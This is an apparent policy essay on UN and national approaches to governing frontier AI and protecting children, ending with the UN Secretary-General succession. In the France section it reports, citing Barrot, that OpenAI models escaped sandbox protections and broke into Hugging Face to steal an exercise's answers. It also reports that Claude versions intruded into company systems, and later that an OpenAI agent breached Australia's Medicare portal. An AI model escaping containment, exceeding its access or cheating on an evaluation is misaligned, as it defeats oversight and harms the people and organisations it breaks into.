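On 19 November 2026, nine days after Guterres's Paris warning, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to the Bloomberg report *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), published in Business Standard.

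Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The two words sound alike, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes an objection to global rules, so "globalist" is probably right. If so, Trump was mainly rejecting bodies like the UN and left more room for American laws. In both versions, he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which could include a strict national law.

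Trump's main reason is competition with China. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, told the Security Council in September that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause, according to 谭. Guterres has asked for common rules rather than a pause, so this argument doesn't answer him.

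The United States does impose its own AI rules on other countries. Days before Trump spoke, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard. The aim is to keep computing power from China and other adversaries.

### China and Russia

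China has asked for international rules since the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when it said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative that October. In 2025, a vice foreign minister told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, in contrast to Trump.

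China's position is much closer to Guterres's than the American one is, but so far China has had to give up little for it. China has not offered in any of these statements to let outsiders inspect its laboratories. It has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would give it a second forum if it dislikes the direction of the UN's work.

Guterres doesn't treat WAICO, the Chinese body, as a rival. In *Secretary-General*, a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Guterres (2026) called it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. He praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" because developing countries can adapt open models to their own needs. He also repeated his demand for proof that AI is safe before it reaches a child, but he didn't explain how that would work for open models.

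Russia agrees that humans must keep control of AI but wants each state to decide how. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September that international talks must be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus, 谭 reports. Requiring consensus would let any government block a decision, and a strictly intergovernmental process would leave little room for the scientists and companies that now take part in the Global Dialogue.

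### France, Britain and the European Union

France has done the most to bring frontier AI before the Security Council. It held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called the high-level meeting of 23 September, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

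Barrot gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, he wrote, OpenAI models got around protections meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. In separate incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without authorisation and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had already promised to make their models more secure. Barrot expects international regulation to take time but calls the effort irreversible, despite opposition from the United States.

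France is also working outside the UN, through its G7 presidency and the Paris Call. On 9 November Macron held a working session on AI safety with about fifty participants by video, according to the Élysée. Using several forums is sensible when any one may stall, though it gives companies more choice about which promises to make. France has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council but far less frontier AI than the United States or China, so UN rules would probably increase its influence.

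Britain's foreign secretary told the September meeting that governments must ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that countries will get AI's full benefits only once regulation is in place. 谭 does not report the minister calling for the UN to do the regulating.

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, in addition to the duties towards children described earlier. A UN baseline would help the EU if it brought other countries closer to those rules, but companies could cite a weak baseline as the accepted standard and lobby the EU to relax its stricter duties.

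The EU and Britain also have a route to international AI rules that doesn't depend on all 193 UN members. In 2024 both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as did the United States under President Joe Biden. The convention doesn't cover national security, so it would be a poor basis for controlling the most dangerous uses of frontier models.

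### Countries that want computing power and a vote

At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley said every country should have the chance to "build, test and use AI on its own terms", according to Xinhua. Many governments in the Global South face the risks of frontier AI without owning any of it. A framework that dealt only with safety could give them new rules to follow without easing their shortage of chips.

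Guterres has adopted much of this argument. In Shanghai he said a third of humanity is still offline and developing countries get little of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. He asked for affordable computing power and "a seat at the table" for every nation. The General Assembly has already adopted by consensus a resolution on building AI capacity that China helped advance.

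A vote matters to these countries because, as with the American chip rule, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand may have to follow rules they had no formal say in. In the General Assembly, each has one vote, the same as the United States. But the Assembly can't force anyone to supply chips, so promises of computing power depend on the governments and companies that have it. Those promises could still help a framework pass, since a government with no AI industry has more reason to accept safety duties if it gets computing power in return.

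### What the companies asked for

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms "pleaded" with the UN to set controls. Their proposals at the September meeting were more limited.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said the most important decisions can't be made "by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

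Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states assess what frontier models can do. These systems would help governments more than Altman's standards would, because governments could check some of the companies' claims themselves.

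Bengio, of the Scientific Panel, went further than either and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Under licensing, a company needs permission before it goes ahead, so a regulator can stop it, a power that common standards and incident reports don't give anyone.

The executives may well be sincere. Altman and Amodei had both called for slower AI development before the meeting, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Rules that also bind their competitors would let them slow down with less risk of falling behind. But the American government is likely to block UN controls, so asking for them commits the companies to little. Their support for binding rules in Washington would be a better test of their sincerity. The three companies that briefed the Council also didn't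 represent the whole industry, since they did not include Google or Meta, which declined to sign the Paris Call.

### Can the UN act quickly and enforce its decisions?

The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, writes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and now have to deal with technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. One example is a September 2026 statement on terrorism, which was to be the Security Council's first on the subject in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks over its wording, including the language on new technology.

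Yet the Council has also acted fast on the same subject. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. So the UN can produce binding rules in weeks when the permanent members agree. They agreed then because thousands of people had just died, but the purpose of governing frontier AI is to act before a disaster.

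The UN's ordinary pace is fast enough for advice and shared testing methods. Member states agreed to the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Panel it called for published its first assessment less than two years later. That pace is probably too slow for detailed limits on particular models, which would be out of date by the time governments agreed on them.

Enforcement is a harder problem. The United States could veto a binding Security Council resolution, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it rejected international AI controls at the September meeting. Supporters can reply that the UN only needs to supply a common standard for national authorities to enforce, as in aviation. But this doesn't help against a developer whose own government refuses to enforce the standard.

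### What if the United States stays out?

A framework without the United States would leave out about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, even if every other country joined. China has most of the rest, so an agreement between the two countries could achieve more than an agreement among the other 191 UN members, and the two could negotiate it without the UN.

A deal between the United States and China would leave out people in other countries whom their companies' systems affect. For example, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, but Australia would have no seat at such talks. Other countries could join later, but by then the two powers would have settled the terms.

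Other countries have some influence because AI companies want their customers. The EU can set conditions for companies selling there, wherever they are based. Such conditions are much more useful for child safety than for preventing loss of control. Spain can act when a chatbot becomes available to children there, but a model can break out of a test inside a laboratory before anyone has bought it, as Barrot says OpenAI's models did in July.

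### Censorship and lost innovation

At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Many UN members censor their citizens, and a government could silence its critics by invoking a global duty to prevent "harmful" answers.

For frontier AI, negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting the rules to dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon or get around its operators' controls needn't involve judging anyone's political opinions. Guterres also wants the rules to be grounded in international law and to protect human rights. In 2021, the UN human rights office recommended that states ban AI applications that can't comply with human rights law (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

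The censorship objection is stronger against child-safety rules. A child-safety test has to assess what a chatbot tells children, and governments disagree deeply about some of the answers. One government may want a chatbot to reassure a gay 14-year-old and give accurate information, while another may classify the same answer as harmful to children. Governments setting a common test would have to leave such questions to national law or choose a side. Age checks also give governments that want to monitor their citizens a way to link names to private conversations.

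The worry about innovation is reasonable too. If American companies followed strict rules and Chinese companies secretly didn't, the United States would lose some of its lead and the world would be no safer. Supporters of UN rules can reply that common rules bind both countries equally, but that is convincing only if each can check that the other is complying, which neither can yet do reliably. Better verification would probably weaken the American objection more than further calls for cooperation.

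Rules can be useful without slowing development much. For example, sharing incident reports would cost a company far less than delaying a release, and could prevent another company from repeating its mistake.

### Is child protection easier to agree on?

States have accepted far more commitments on protecting children. The Convention on the Rights of the Child binds nearly all of them, and 26 have backed the work plan of the coalition on children and AI. Nearly everyone agrees that sexual images of children should be illegal. Even Trump, who opposes global AI regulation, signed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The American law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them.

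Agreement on frontier AI is weaker and may have declined in places. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Governments created the two UN bodies that year, but only to advise and discuss.

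Child protection also needs less international agreement. A country that requires safer chatbots protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, and its regulator can check compliance by opening an account and asking the chatbot questions. Governments most need to agree on dangerous models, because no country can protect itself alone from one trained elsewhere. That agreement is also the hardest to reach, because such models are much harder to check.

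The advantage mostly disappears with the pledge's first rule, which no government is known to have adopted for general chatbots. Such a rule would cover the same companies and products as rules for frontier AI, and could delay releases just as much. The American objection to international controls would probably apply too, whatever American politicians think about protecting children. Agreement should be easiest on removing abuse images, and perhaps on referring children in crisis to help.

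### Guterres's departure

By 4 December the Security Council still hadn't chosen a successor, with less than four weeks of Guterres's term left. Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains that a candidate needs at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for the leading candidates in the secret straw poll of 30 November:

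| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The UN Charter doesn't state what happens if the Security Council can't agree on Guterres's successor, according to *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (Massoud, 2026). Some diplomats think a senior UN official could run the organisation as a caretaker. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would continue because the General Assembly created them. The AI Child Safety Pledge is more vulnerable because it depends on a Secretary-General asking companies to sign it, and a caretaker would have less standing to press them.

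No successor to Guterres has been chosen, but two candidates have relevant records. Grynspan heads the UN's trade and development agency, which warned in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from major discussions on AI governance. The agency proposed a shared global facility to give more countries access to computing power. Grossi runs the UN's nuclear agency and has promoted nuclear power for AI data centres. His knowledge of international inspection would be useful if governments ever agreed to inspect AI developers.

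Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, consider building on the Panel's report and Guterres's initiatives a key task for the next Secretary-General. But whoever is chosen has to be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, and ABC News lists AI among the issues that divide the permanent members. Candidates therefore have good reason to avoid promising strict rules for frontier AI. They risk less by promising to protect children or widen access to computing power.
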